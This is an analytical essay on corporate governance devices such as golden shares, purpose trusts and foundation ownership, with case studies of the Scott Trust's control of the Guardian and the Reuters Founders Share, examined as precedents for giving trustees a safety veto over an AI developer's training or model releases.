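# Golden shares, foundation ownership and purpose trusts as precedents for a safety veto over AI development

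## How owners, directors and trustees share control of a company

Most companies answer to their shareholders, most of whom want the company to make money. In a few companies, the founders or a government have given lasting power over the company's direction to a trust, a foundation or the holder of a single special share, and the people who exercise that power do not personally gain when profits rise. The Guardian newspaper, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and India's Tata group all have such an arrangement. So does Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and in 2023 set up a trust with power over the choice of its directors.

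Golden shares, foundation ownership and purpose trusts are the nearest precedents for the proposal that independent trustees should be able to stop an AI developer from training or releasing a model they think is dangerous. Whether trustees could resist investors, staff and customers who want the model depends partly on their resolve and partly on company law, which determines what they may do and how quickly.

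### Shares, votes and directors

A share gives its owner rights to money, such as part of the dividends and of whatever remains if the company closes, and rights to vote. Delaware state law, which governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, gives each share one vote unless the company has arranged otherwise (Delaware Code, *Meetings of stockholders*). By default, then, shareholders have votes in proportion to their financial stake.

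A company can separate voting power from financial stake by issuing several classes of share. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows classes with full, limited or no voting rights, and with special rights, which the company normally writes into its certificate of incorporation (its charter). Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives the example of technology companies whose founders hold shares with ten votes each while the public's shares carry one vote or none. If the public's shares carry one vote, a founder with 10 of every 100 shares casts 100 votes against the public's 90, and controls the company with a tenth of the money at stake.

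Delaware law also allows more unusual ways of dividing control. In *Colon v. Bumble*, the court upheld a charter that gave the same share one vote or ten depending on who held it, according to Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Confirms Enforceability of Identity Based Voting Stock*. A share's rights may also depend on events outside the charter, including a decision by another person or body. Under that rule, a charter could, for instance, create a share that gains its votes only when an outside evaluator reports a specified danger.

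Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors. Under the *Board of directors* section of the Delaware Code, the directors run the company or supervise the managers who do. A majority of the board makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present decides. Shareholders do not vote on products. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, explains that business decisions generally belong to the board, though some major transactions also need shareholders' consent.

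The statute allows the charter to provide otherwise, and even to give some of the board's powers to someone else. A charter clause is therefore the most legally secure way to gain a say over matters that directors normally decide. In a dispute over this provision, Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, said that the statute prevails when market practice conflicts with it.

Shareholders can also dismiss directors. In Delaware the holders of a majority of the votes can normally do so without giving a reason. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. On a staggered board, where directors' terms end in different years, shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter says otherwise.

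### The devices that give control to an outsider

A golden share is a share, often a single one with no economic value, that carries a veto or another special power over named decisions. ECGI's *Golden shares and new state capitalism* traces its rise to the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, when governments sold utilities, telephone companies and defence firms but kept one share with extraordinary control rights. A clause in the company's charter (in Britain, its articles of association) attaches the power to the share. According to Oxera's *Special rights in privatised EU companies* (2018), the share's nominal value does not matter, and a state can hold special rights like these without owning any shares.

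A self-governing foundation has no owners and must follow its charter. It controls a business without any special clause, because a founder or the founder's heirs gave or sold it enough voting shares. It votes like any other dominant shareholder, so its everyday power is to choose directors.

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead. Someone creates one by signing a trust deed in a jurisdiction that recognises such trusts. The Delaware statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, allows any declared purpose, charitable or not, that is not impossible to attain. English law requires the purpose to be charitable. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* explains that a court needs somebody in whose favour it can order the trustees to perform.

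Steward-ownership aims to keep a company's votes with people who are committed to its purpose and cannot sell those votes for private gain. Oregon State Bar's *2019 Or L Ch 162 report and law Stewardship Trusts* (2025) stresses that the people making business decisions do not benefit directly from higher profits, and so can weigh the interests of employees and customers over a longer period. Several legal forms can serve this aim, including a noncharitable purpose trust that holds the company's shares. Oregon passed a statute for such trusts in 2019.

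Unlike the other structures, the public benefit corporation does not shift any votes. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, it is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit. A company becomes one by naming that benefit and identifying itself as a public benefit corporation in its charter. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as individuals, and a decision satisfies the balancing rule if it is informed and disinterested and someone of sound judgment would approve it. This gives a board legal cover to delay a risky product, but nearly as much cover to release it. Ordinary shareholders still elect the board.

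### Seven directors and a risky product

Suppose a Delaware company has built a product that some of its seven directors think is dangerous. The board votes five to two to release it in 14 days. A trust outside the company holds one special share. The trustees' options depend on which power the charter attached to that share.

If the share carries a veto right, the charter forbids the company to release such a product without the trust's written consent. The trustees can block the release in one step, and in as little as a day, by meeting, refusing consent and telling the company. All seven directors keep their seats and five still want the release, but the company cannot lawfully go ahead. If it tries, the trustees can ask a court to enforce the charter. The veto depends on careful drafting because it covers only the decisions the charter names. A veto over "new products", for example, leaves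 unclear whether an upgrade counts.

Suppose instead that the share carries the power to appoint directors, and the trust elects four of the seven. Two of those four vote for release, along with the three directors investors chose. The trustees can't overrule that vote. To block the release, they have to remove the two appointees who voted for it and get both seats filled, because with the seats empty the board still favours release by three to two. Under the statute's default rule, the two remaining appointees can fill the seats. The new board then has to meet and vote again. The release fails by four to three if both new directors oppose it, but goes ahead by the same margin if management persuades just one of them. The new directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so the trustees can pick people whose judgment they trust but can't give them orders.

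Delaware shareholders can remove a director by signing a written consent, with no meeting or prior notice, unless the charter rules this out. If it does, the trust needs a shareholders' meeting, which requires 10 to 60 days' notice, and only the board or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting. A director who disputes the removal can go to the Court of Chancery, and the statute sets no deadline for a ruling.

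The number of seats matters just as much. A trust that elects three of seven directors can replace all three every week and still lose four to three. (Delaware does allow a charter to give some directors extra votes. Three directors with two votes each would outvote four with one.)

Removing a director takes longer under British law. Suppose a foundation holds most of the votes in a British company with the same 14-day timetable. The *Companies Act 2006* lets it remove a director by a simple majority, but only at a meeting, because the director has a right to be heard, according to the Act's explanatory notes. The foundation must give the company at least 28 days' notice of the resolution, according to Company Law Club's *Removal of a director from office*. Once shareholders have validly asked for a meeting, the directors have 21 days to call it and may set a date up to 28 days after that,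 a total of 49 days. If the directors don't call the meeting, the shareholders can call it themselves under *Resolutions and meetings* (2018), Part 13 of the Act, for a date within three months of the day the directors' duty arose. A well-advised foundation would avoid these requirements by writing its own right of removal into the articles, which the Act allows.

Finally, suppose the share carries only an information right, which legally entitles the trustees to hear of a decision before it takes effect. They learn of the vote on the first day and can write to the board, argue with individual directors and, if confidentiality terms allow, go to the press. The five directors can still release the product on schedule.

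| Power | Steps needed to stop the release | Waiting time the law imposes | Where things stand on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto right | Trustees refuse consent | None | Blocked |
| Appointment power, by written consent | Remove two directors, fill both seats, hold a new board vote | None, but finding and briefing candidates takes time | Blocked if both newcomers agree |
| Appointment power, by Delaware meeting | Call a meeting, then the same three steps | At least 10 days | Blocked only if the new board votes within about four days |
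| Appointment power, by British meeting | Request a meeting, then the same three steps | 28 to 49 days, or up to three months if the directors stall | Released |
| Information right | None available; trustees can only object | Not applicable | Released, unless the directors change their minds |

The two stronger powers depend on the information right, because every count in the table starts on the day the trustees find out. Ordinary shareholders in Delaware have no general right to advance notice of a product decision. They can demand to inspect records, under oath and for a proper purpose, and can go to court if the company refuses or doesn't respond within five business days. They mostly get minutes and papers from decisions already taken. A trust that wants earlier warning needs the charter or a contract to provide it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman,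 describes a special class of shares that carries both the power to elect directors and the right to advance notice of certain key board actions. The three lawyers helped to design the arrangement.

### Why AI developers raise the question

A pause veto is a power to stop an AI developer from training, continuing to train or releasing a model on safety grounds. The Delaware provisions above don't seem to rule it out, given how freely a charter can reassign the board's powers. Drafting one is harder than drafting a veto over the sale of a subsidiary, because somebody must propose a sale, whereas training continues until somebody stops it. A veto that applied only to proposals couldn't stop a training run already under way. The charter would have to let the holder order a halt, or make the company return for consent at fixed points during the run.

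The larger difficulty is that during a pause the developer keeps paying for chips and salaries while the model brings in no revenue, and customers can move to a rival that did not wait. Shareholders and staff feel that loss at once. The harm that the pause may have prevented is uncertain and would fall mostly on outsiders, and nobody will see it if the pause works.

Competition also gives the people who want to continue a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. On that view a long pause damages the mission too, and a sincere trustee might refuse to order one. If a less careful rival releases a similar model a month later, the pause may have achieved very little. But this reasoning applies to every model a leading developer will ever build, so without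 a limit it would rule out ever stopping. That is a good reason to give the decision to someone with no stake in the sales. Such a person might still not use the power, since many vetoes exist on paper but have never been used.

### Five questions for each arrangement

The law allows so many combinations that the name of a device reveals little about its strength. Five questions reveal more.

1. What may the holder decide? The answer is a veto, an appointment power, an information right or some mixture, together with the list of decisions it covers and the notice the holder gets.

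2. Who picks the holder? It may be a government, the company itself or the serving trustees, who choose their own successors. If a company's directors choose the trustees and the trustees choose the directors, the check is circular.

3. Who pays for it? A foundation with a large shareholding lives on dividends, so a decision that cuts profits also cuts its own budget. The holder of a share with no economic value has no such income, and may need the company's money to hire the lawyers and engineers who would help it to say no.

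4. Who can abolish the power? The override threshold is the share of votes, or the consent, needed to change or remove it. A Delaware charter amendment starts with a resolution of the board and then goes to a stockholder vote under the Delaware Code. A class of shares also gets its own separate vote on any change that would harm its special rights, a rule that Seitz (2024), Delaware's chief justice, set out in a case about Fox and Snap. A lone golden share is a class of one, so its holder can normally refuse. The founders can weaken that protection in advance by writing a different threshold into the documents. Where a purpose trust holds the share, the trust's purpose is a second target, and the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) limits the ways of altering it.

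5. Who can sue if the holder or the directors neglect the purpose? In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. In a private company worth $100 billion that means a stake of about $2 billion; once the company lists on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. A Delaware purpose trust relies on an enforcer, a person with legal standing to hold the trustees to the purpose. The trust deed names the enforcer, and the Court of Chancery appoints one if nobody is willing and able to serve. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, wrote that title into the statute and confirmed that a deed may give one person the exclusive right to sue. When a deed does so and that person stays silent, nobody else can bring the case. Someone with a particular interest in the purpose may still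 be able to ask the court to replace the enforcer, unless the deed closes that route as well, but a general public interest does not qualify.

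## The Scott Trust and the Guardian

The Guardian's owners have taken no profit from it since 1936. The paper has lost money for much of that time, so its trustees have repeatedly had to choose between pursuing their purpose and limiting its losses.

### How the family gave up its shares

The Guardian began in Manchester in 1821. C. P. Scott edited it for more than fifty years and bought it in 1907. He died in January 1932, and his son Edward, who had succeeded him as editor, drowned four months later. Edward's shares passed to his brother John Russell Scott, who ran the business side and now controlled the whole company.

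Another death could have ended the Scott family's control of the papers, because British heirs paid death duties, a tax on what the dead person had owned, and John's holding was large. The biographical article *John Russell Scott* values the Manchester Guardian and its sister paper, the Manchester Evening News, at over £1 million. To pay the tax, his heirs might have had to close the papers or sell them to a proprietor who would change their liberal politics. In June 1936 he transferred both papers to trustees, with an instruction to run them as nearly as they could on the same principles as before. His adviser Gavin Simonds, a future Lord Chancellor, warned him that this was "very repugnant to the law of England", because he was trying to give up a property right.

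John Scott kept some control by chairing the trust and holding the sole right to appoint trustees. By 1948 changes in tax law seemed to have made the original trust liable to the duties it was meant to avoid, so he replaced it with a new one, gave up that right and let the trustees choose their own successors. He died five months after signing the new deed. The tax authority still claimed death duty, and dropped the claim only after three years of legal argument.

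All eight trustees in 1948 had connections with the company. Four were C. P. Scott's grandsons, and the paper's editor at the time, A. P. Wadsworth, was the first chairman. The trust was therefore safe from an outside buyer, but it wasn't especially independent of the people who ran the paper.

The trust also had to end some day, since English law limits the life of a non-charitable trust, whereas a company can last indefinitely. In October 2008 the trustees wound up the trust and moved its assets to a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, whose directors took over the trustees' role. The company's articles prohibit dividends, and the trustees announced that nobody could alter its core purpose.

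That last assurance may be too strong. Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can usually change even a specially protected article if they all agree. According to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), five of the directors hold all the shares equally, have no personal interest in them, and must pass them to another director when they leave the board. If the usual rule applies, those five could rewrite the purpose unanimously, though the change would have to be consistent with their duties as directors. Outsiders would struggle to stop them, because the company isn't a charity and so has no charity regulator, and the only shareholders who could sue are directors. In practice, the clause is protected because it would be hard to find five trustees who all want to abandon it.

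### What the trustees may decide

The Scott Trust's core purpose is "to secure the financial and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". The trust also promotes press freedom and liberal journalism elsewhere, as far as that fits with the core purpose. The trustees' 1992 version added that the Guardian should be a quality national newspaper without party affiliation, remain faithful to its liberal tradition, and be run efficiently as a "profit-seeking enterprise". Trustees could therefore cite the purpose as easily to approve cuts as to refuse them.

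The Scott Trust's board recruits its own members, normally for five years with one renewal. Members of the Scott family may stay for up to 20 years. One director is a serving Guardian journalist, whom the board chooses after an advisory staff vote, but that person doesn't represent the staff. The editor-in-chief also has a seat, and nobody can become chair without the editor's written approval. The board appoints the editor, so this check on its power is partly circular.

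The trustees' pay gives them little reason to chase profits. In the year to March 2025, most received £14,000 and the chair received £68,000, the same as the year before, although the group had gone from a profit to a loss. Their ties to management are closer. The editor earned £602,000 from her executive job, and five directors shared £92,000 for other services to the group.

A separate company, Guardian Media Group, runs the business under its own board. The trust is its sole shareholder, approves its budgets and three-year plan, and makes the final decision if the boards disagree. At least 75% of the trust's directors must approve some decisions, including a sale of a significant part of the Guardian, a merger of the operating company or a material change to the paper's business model. With 12 directors, four can block any of these by voting against it.

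The trust protects the journalism mainly by choosing the editor, who then decides what to publish. The trustees can veto a sale of the paper and remove an editor who isn't serving the trust's purpose, but they do not approve stories. A trustee who thought an article would do serious harm could argue against it or try to have the editor dismissed, but the article would probably appear long before either effort succeeded.

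### The Times merger of 1966

In the mid-1960s the Guardian was losing money, and the Manchester Evening News was covering its losses. The most serious attempt to end the Guardian's separate existence came in 1966, when Laurence Scott, John's son and the chairman of the operating company, pursued a merger with The Times. His cousin Richard Scott, a Guardian journalist who chaired the trust, resisted.

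Laurence could argue that a merger served the trust's own purpose, because if the Guardian was going to fail alone, a merged paper might preserve more of its journalism than closure would. The chief executive of any purpose-driven company is likely to make this kind of argument to its trustees, and because it may be true, it is harder to refuse than an appeal to profit.

The merger did not happen, and the Guardian carried on alone. Roy Thomson, a Canadian newspaper owner, bought The Times instead. His family company later bought Reuters and took on its Trust Principles.

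The trust's ownership of the paper clearly helped Richard Scott resist the merger. The company's chairman needed the trust's consent, and the trust had no shareholders hoping for a good price. The proposal also had to come before the trustees, which gave them an obvious moment to object. But Richard Scott was able to refuse because the Evening News was still making money. Had both papers been losing money, the trustees might have had to choose between merger and closure, even with the same legal powers. Thomson's purchase of the other paper also made that merger impossible, so nobody knows how long the trustees would have held out against a second or third proposal.

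### From Auto Trader to an endowment

The Guardian continued to depend on more profitable businesses owned by the trust. These included the Evening News and Auto Trader, a marketplace for second-hand cars that later became the most valuable of them. The trust eventually sold both.

John Scott's 1936 trust deed covered the Manchester Evening News as well as the Guardian, and without the Evening News's profits the Guardian might not have survived the 1960s. But by 1992 the trust's statement of purpose named only the Guardian, and in 2010 the trust sold the Evening News and 31 other regional papers to the publisher Trinity Mirror.

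The Guardian's publishing company lost £30.9 million in the year to spring 2013. In March 2014 its parent group sold its 50.1% stake in Auto Trader to the investment firm Apax Partners for £619 million. With the £253.7 million of cash and investments it already held, the group then had roughly £870 million. The sale replaced a share in one company's future profits with a fund that the trust could spread across many investments and draw on when the paper lost money.

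The fund didn't end the financial pressure, and its value fell from £838.3 million in July 2015 to £740 million in January 2016. In March 2016 the group announced 250 job cuts and a plan to break even within three years. By April 2018 the fund was worth £1.01 billion.

The trustees have since made the company that now manages the fund a direct subsidiary of the trust, to separate its assets from the management of Guardian Media Group (Scott Trust Endowment, 2025). The trust company's own net assets rose from £1.1 million to about £1.07 billion in the year to March 2024, which probably reflects this change. The operating company's managers now have to ask another board for money, an arrangement that any trustee who expects to disagree with management would want.

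The figures for the year to March 2026 come from Press Gazette's *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*. Those for the two earlier years come from the trust's audited accounts.

| Year to March | Revenue | Paid by digital readers | Cash outflow | Endowment at year end | Outflow as share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £257.8m | £88.2m | £36.5m | £1,274.9m | 2.9% |
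| 2025 | £275.9m | £107.3m | £24.3m | £1,246.3m | 1.9% |
| 2026 | £282m | £126m | £17m | £1.35bn | 1.3% |

Cash outflow is the most useful measure of how long the fund can last, though management decides which items count towards it. Other measures look worse or better. For the year to March 2025 the group reported an operating loss of £43.0 million but a loss after tax of only £12.9 million, because gains of £21.6 million and a tax credit offset much of the operating loss. MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Reports Worldwide Revenue Hike* quotes Ole Jacob Sunde, the trust's chair, who called that year's cash outflow "still a substantial number" but described much of it as deliberate investment in journalism and technology.

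If the paper lost £17 million every year and the investments earned nothing, the £1.35 billion endowment would last 79 years. The endowment grew by about £100 million in the year to March 2026, roughly six times the paper's loss, though it had shrunk by £28.6 million the year before. No creditor or investor can require the Guardian to change its journalism to make money.

### The sale of the Observer

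The group bought the Observer, a Sunday newspaper, in 1993. In December 2024 it agreed to sell the paper to Tortoise Media, a much younger news company, and the sale was completed on 22 April 2025. The price was cash and shares, according to the accounts. The trust also invested in Tortoise, which brought its stake to 9%, and took a seat on the board. Tortoise promised to protect the Observer's editorial independence and to write the trust's liberal values and journalistic standards into its editorial code. Many of the journalists opposed the sale, including with a two-day strike, according to Newsjunkie's *Scott Trust Limited*.

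The trustees' defence starts from the purpose clause, which names the Guardian but not the Observer. In a letter to staff, the chair of the Scott Trust (2024) said he was responsible for the Guardian's financial health and editorial independence, which meant constantly finding ways to adapt. The trust argues that the two papers faced different problems, because the Guardian was expanding abroad and online while the Observer needed investment in a digital presence that the group itself called "long overdue". It argues that a buyer focused on the Observer might provide that investment, and that the trust could still promote liberal journalism through its stake and the promises it had obtained. By this argument, the trustees did what their purpose required, even though it made them unpopular with people they employed.

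To a journalist on strike, the same facts could look like trustees helping management to shed a costly title. The endowment was worth more than £1.2 billion, and the cash outflow of the entire group, Observer included, had been £36.5 million in the last full year before the deal, so nobody was forcing a sale. The group had owned the Observer for 31 years and underinvested in it, leaving it without a digital presence, and then gave the need for investment as a reason to sell. The trust's board and the operating company had reviewed the paper's ownership together, so staff who hoped to appeal to the trustees found them already involved in the decision. The staff couldn't vote on the sale, and the one journalist on the trust's board was not there to represent them.

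The disagreement is partly about the words "in perpetuity". A trustee who takes them literally can always argue that the Guardian may need the Observer's funding in fifty years. That reasoning would justify selling anything the clause doesn't name, however large the endowment, so it is little help in judging whether this sale was wise. The trustees' legal case seems strong, because the core purpose takes priority over the wider one.

 

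Their case on necessity is weaker, because they could have afforded to keep the paper and invest in it for years.

The sale's results don't settle the argument. Press Gazette reports that the group lost around £18 million a year in print revenue by selling the Observer, and that editorial headcount fell from 913 to 865 through redundancies and transfers. Total revenue rose by 2% and the cash outflow fell, but reader payments grew by 17% in the same year, so the sale may have had little to do with the improvement. The Observer's independence now depends on promises by Tortoise. With a 9% stake and one board seat, the Scott Trust hears about decisions and can object to them, but can't block them.

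In 1966 the trust's chairman opposed the company's management. In 2024 the trustees and managers agreed, and the staff opposed them. Trustees with a pause veto over an AI developer might have to oppose management and staff at once.

### How much was law and how much was money

The Scott Trust owned the Guardian, the Evening News and the Observer, and appointed the editors of all three. Only the Guardian was named in the trust's modern purpose clause, and it is the only one of the three the trust still owns. The comparison is rough, because the papers differed in other ways and regional newspapers were in decline everywhere by 2010. Still, it suggests that the owner's legal duty to protect a particular paper protected it more than the owner's high principles did.

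The law also kept the money in the group, because the Scott Trust's directors could not pay a dividend to themselves or anyone else. Ordinary shareholders who received £619 million for a stake in a car-sales business would probably have wanted much of it as a dividend, and few would have set it aside to cover a newspaper's losses.

But the trust's legal form did not provide the money to run the paper. The trust had full ownership in 1966, when losses put the paper's future in doubt, and in 2016, when the paper cut 250 jobs after the fund shrank. Both times, what the trustees could refuse depended on how much money they had. The endowment matters more than a sister company's current profits because it doesn't depend on one business continuing to do well, and because the trustees control it directly. That is the strongest argument that an endowment is what makes independence last. Survival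 statistics for foundation-owned firms provide a broader test of this argument.

Readers now contribute far more than the endowment does. *Viner says Guardian has seen decade of booming foreign and reader revenue* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that digital reader revenue grew from nothing to £125 million in ten years. Anna Bateson, the group's chief executive, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the nonprofit structure had helped to attract record donations in the United States, where donations make up about 71% of revenue. People may give more readily to a newspaper whose owners can't take the money as profit. Readers can stop giving at any time, though, and an editor who relies on them may hesitate to offend them, a pressure that endowment income doesn't create.

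I think the Guardian survived mostly because it had money, and that the money was still there to spend because of the law.

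## The Reuters Founders Share and the Thomson takeover

Unlike the Guardian's trustees, who own the newspaper they protect, the trustees of Reuters, the international news agency, hold only one special share in its parent company, the Founders Share. Investors can buy ordinary shares on the stock market. In 2007 the Thomson family, which had bought The Times four decades earlier, wanted to buy Reuters too and needed the trustees to relax a limit on share ownership.

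### From a wartime agreement to a single share

In 1941 Reuters belonged to the Press Association, a British news agency, which planned to sell half of the shares to newspaper proprietors. The owners were worried about wartime censorship and propaganda, according to a history published by the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018). They discussed safeguards with the government and signed an agreement of trust. Its principles, drafted by William Haley, required that no single interest, group or faction dominate Reuters, that nobody interfere with its integrity, independence or freedom from bias, and that Reuters spend enough to keep its leading position in international news.

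This agreement needed no outside enforcer because its signatories owned all the shares. In 1984 the owners decided to list Reuters on the stock market, where anyone could buy shares without accepting the agreement. They therefore set up a separate company to enforce it, and Reuters issued that company a Founders Share with a face value of £1.

The directors of that company are the trustees. The Founders Share let them cap any shareholder at 15% of Reuters and veto certain changes to its constitution. Anyone who went over 15% would lose the votes on their holding until Reuters' board had sold the excess. The limit applied unless the trustees agreed to relax it, so they could block a takeover by doing nothing. The trustees write that attacks on Reuters' independence after 1984 failed because they absolutely refused to relax the limit, but they don't name the attackers.

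There are now five Trust Principles. In the current wording, on the company's page Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, they are roughly as follows:

1. Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction.
2. Thomson Reuters must always preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias.
3. Reuters must supply unbiased and reliable news to the media, businesses, governments and its other customers.
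4. Thomson Reuters must pay due regard to the many interests it serves besides the media.
5. Thomson Reuters must spare no effort to develop its news and other services, so as to keep its leading position.

The first and fifth principles can conflict, because selling Reuters to a rich owner who will pay for expansion may be the best way to satisfy the fifth while plainly breaching the first.

### Thomson's bid

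Thomson, a Canadian information group, proposed to buy Reuters in early 2007. The New York Sun's *Thomson Wins Approval for $17.6B Takeover of Reuters* called the trustees' backing "a crucial first step". Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, controlled Thomson and would own a majority of the merged group, more than three times the 15% limit.

The trustees agreed to an exception. They designated Woodbridge an "Approved Person", which means that the ownership limits do not apply to it. In return they obtained four undertakings:

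- Woodbridge would support the Principles and use its votes to give effect to them.
- Woodbridge would not transfer its shares to anyone who had not agreed to support the Principles, unless the trustees consented.
- If Woodbridge's holding fell to 35% or below, the trustees' previous rights would revive.
- The merged company would adopt the Principles for its whole business, including the parts that had never belonged to Reuters.

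The takeover closed in April 2008. The trustees said they had relied on these assurances and the legal protections behind them, and had concluded that the deal would help secure Reuters' finances. They also had a competitive argument for the merger, which reduced the number of major suppliers of financial data and news from three to two and put the new company slightly ahead of Bloomberg, the market leader. If the trustees had refused, Reuters would have had to compete alone against both Bloomberg and Thomson.

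The obvious objection to the takeover is that the first Principle forbids the company from passing into the hands of any one interest. The merged company adopted a version that applied this rule to Thomson Reuters itself, just as one family took control of it. *The Trust Principles*, published by The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff, recalls that the Financial Times quoted Pehr Gyllenhammar, then the trustees' chairman, as saying: "The future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles". He may have meant only that the Principles are no use to a bankrupt agency, which is reasonable. But his job was to uphold the Principles, and the same reasoning would excuse almost any concession to a buyer with enough money.

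A second objection is that the trustees can't revoke the exception for as long as the Thomson family controls Woodbridge (Thomson Reuters, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). If a later generation of the family broke its undertakings, the trustees could try to enforce them but couldn't simply bring back the 15% limit.

The exception also left few situations in which the Founders Share's special votes could be used. Under the present rules, the share gains those votes when an unapproved shareholder reaches 15%, or when somebody acquires or tries to acquire control by reaching 30%. The trustees can then cast enough votes, alone or together with Approved Persons, to cancel the newcomer's votes or to pass or defeat any resolution. But a 2026 ownership filing for Thomson Reuters puts the family's holding at 70.56%, leaving 29.44% for everyone else. An outsider would need more than half of those remaining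 shares to reach 15%, and could not reach 30% even by buying all of them, unless Woodbridge sold shares or the company issued many new ones.

### The Blackstone sale and the news contract

In January 2018 Thomson Reuters agreed to sell 55% of its financial data business, which included the old Reuters terminals, to funds managed by the private equity firm Blackstone. It expected gross proceeds of about $17 billion, according to Legal Monitor's *Norton Rose Fulbright acts for Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company* (2018). The trustees had their own law firm for the negotiations. The terminals carried Reuters news, so the sale risked separating the news agency from the business that used its work and helped pay for it.

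The solution was a 30-year contract, running to 2048, under which the data business, renamed Refinitiv, would buy news from Reuters. Thomson Reuters announced a minimum payment of $325 million a year, or nearly $10 billion in total. Refinitiv later became part of the London Stock Exchange Group, which the contract made Thomson Reuters' largest customer in 2025, with about 5% of revenues. Reuters' revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $232 million, according to Finviz, so even the original minimum would supply about 35% of it, and the price has risen since.

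The trustees got this by agreeing to narrow the Principles. The first and third had covered all of Thomson Reuters since the takeover, and now cover only Reuters. In exchange, Thomson Reuters promised to keep Reuters as a separate business unit and to get the trustees' consent for any sale of it. The first Principle, that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, still seems at odds with its ownership, since Reuters belongs entirely to a company in which one family has 70% of the votes.

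Thomson Reuters' *First Amended and Restated Reuters Support Agreement* (2020) commits the company to invest all of the licence fees from the contract in Reuters. The company needs the trustees' consent to amend the contract in a way that reduces the annual fee or significantly raises Reuters' costs without reimbursement. A parent could still pass on every dollar of the fee while cutting its other support or charging Reuters more for shared services, so the agreement also requires comparable access to capital and fair allocation of costs. The trustees receive a financial report on Reuters every six months, which management prepares and nobody has to audit.

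In the same agreement, the trustees also accepted that Thomson Reuters satisfies the fifth Principle, as it applies to news, by performing the agreement. This replaced an open-ended duty to spare no effort with a list of specific obligations. The list is easier to enforce, but the trustees gave up the right to argue that Reuters needs more than it provides. Since March 2024 either side has been able to ask for a reassessment, but they must first agree on the criteria, and both must sign any amendment. The trustees have a stronger position if control of Thomson Reuters changes or the news contract ends, because the company must then work with them on any changes they reasonably require.

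Reuters' trustees control no money, unlike the Guardian's trustees, who have an endowment, but they can prevent the parent from renegotiating the contract to Reuters' disadvantage. This protection lasts only as long as the customer keeps paying.

### What the trustees can require of the company

The trustees' powers over Thomson Reuters vary a great deal with the subject, and they are strongest over ownership.

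| Event | What the trustees can do |
|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters wants to sell Reuters, or make a material acquisition or disposal in the news business | Block it by refusing consent |
| Thomson Reuters wants to accept a lower fee for the news contract | Block it by refusing consent |
| Woodbridge plans to vote against the Principles | Require it to vote consistently with them |
| An unapproved shareholder reaches 15% | Cancel that shareholder's votes |
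| The board wants to appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief | Give their views beforehand |
| Reuters runs a biased story, or another division sells a harmful product | Complain to the board |

Thomson Reuters' *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021) requires the company's directors to have due regard to the Principles, but only as far as their other duties allow. The company must warn the trustees of anything that might breach the Principles and keep them informed through regular meetings. The trustees meet at least twice a year, so they depend on management to report anything urgent.

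A nomination committee proposes new trustees, who serve three-year terms up to a maximum of nine years. The committee consists of the trustees' chair and deputy chair, three other trustees, two people whom the chair appoints after consulting the European Court of Human Rights, one member each from three British and Australian press bodies, and currently one representative of Thomson Reuters' board. The chair picks five of the other ten members. This arrangement keeps the company from choosing its own overseers, though it makes the trustees nearly as self-selecting as those of the Scott Trust. The 15 current trustees come from politics, diplomacy, the media and business. In January 2026 the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2026) named Stephen Toope as the next chair.

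The deed protects the trustees' funding unusually well. Thomson Reuters must pay their fees and expenses on demand, including the cost of going to court to enforce the Principles, even against the company itself, and can't withhold the money because of a dispute with them. It must also let them keep about £50,000 in the bank. The trustees are less independent in their administration, because Thomson Reuters chooses the person who provides their secretarial services, and that person gets a copy of every formal notice to the trustees.

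Any single trustee can enforce the deed in court, even if a majority of the trustees would rather not. Journalists, readers and other outsiders have no such right. Changing or ending the deed requires the written consent of the trustees' company and all three press bodies, so Thomson Reuters can't do either alone.

### Deterrent or bargaining chip

The trustees have probably never used the Founders Share's votes to block anything. Their 2018 history, written to explain what the share is for, describes their refusals to relax the 15% limit but no occasion when they cast the share's votes to defeat anything.

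Supporters of the Founders Share can argue that it has worked without its votes being used, because buyers know the trustees could refuse and adjust their offers in advance. No buyer passed the 15% limit between 1984 and 2007 without the trustees' agreement. Thomson needed their support for its takeover and accepted lasting restrictions on its majority holding. In 2018 the trustees' support came with a right to block the sale of Reuters and protection for 30 years of income, and few news agencies have either.

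On the other view, the trustees gave way at the one serious test. It's hard to know how much the share deterred attacks before 2007, since the only account of them comes from the trustees. In 2007 and 2018, the trustees agreed to large deals that came with promises, and changed or suspended a rule each time to allow them. They may also have gained little from some of the promises. Refinitiv's customers wanted Reuters news on their terminals, so Blackstone would probably have signed some long contract anyway.

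The Reuters trustees exchanged the first Principle's ban on concentrated ownership for money and contractual protections, and the news agency may well be safer as a result. The Founders Share gave them the power to make that bargain. A trustee with a pause veto could bargain in the same way, by letting an AI developer release a model in return for more testing or a slower launch. Often that would be a good outcome. But if the model is too dangerous to release on any terms, the trustee has to refuse, and the Reuters trustees' experience since 2007 includes no example of a refusal.

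### The union's proposals of 2025 and 2026

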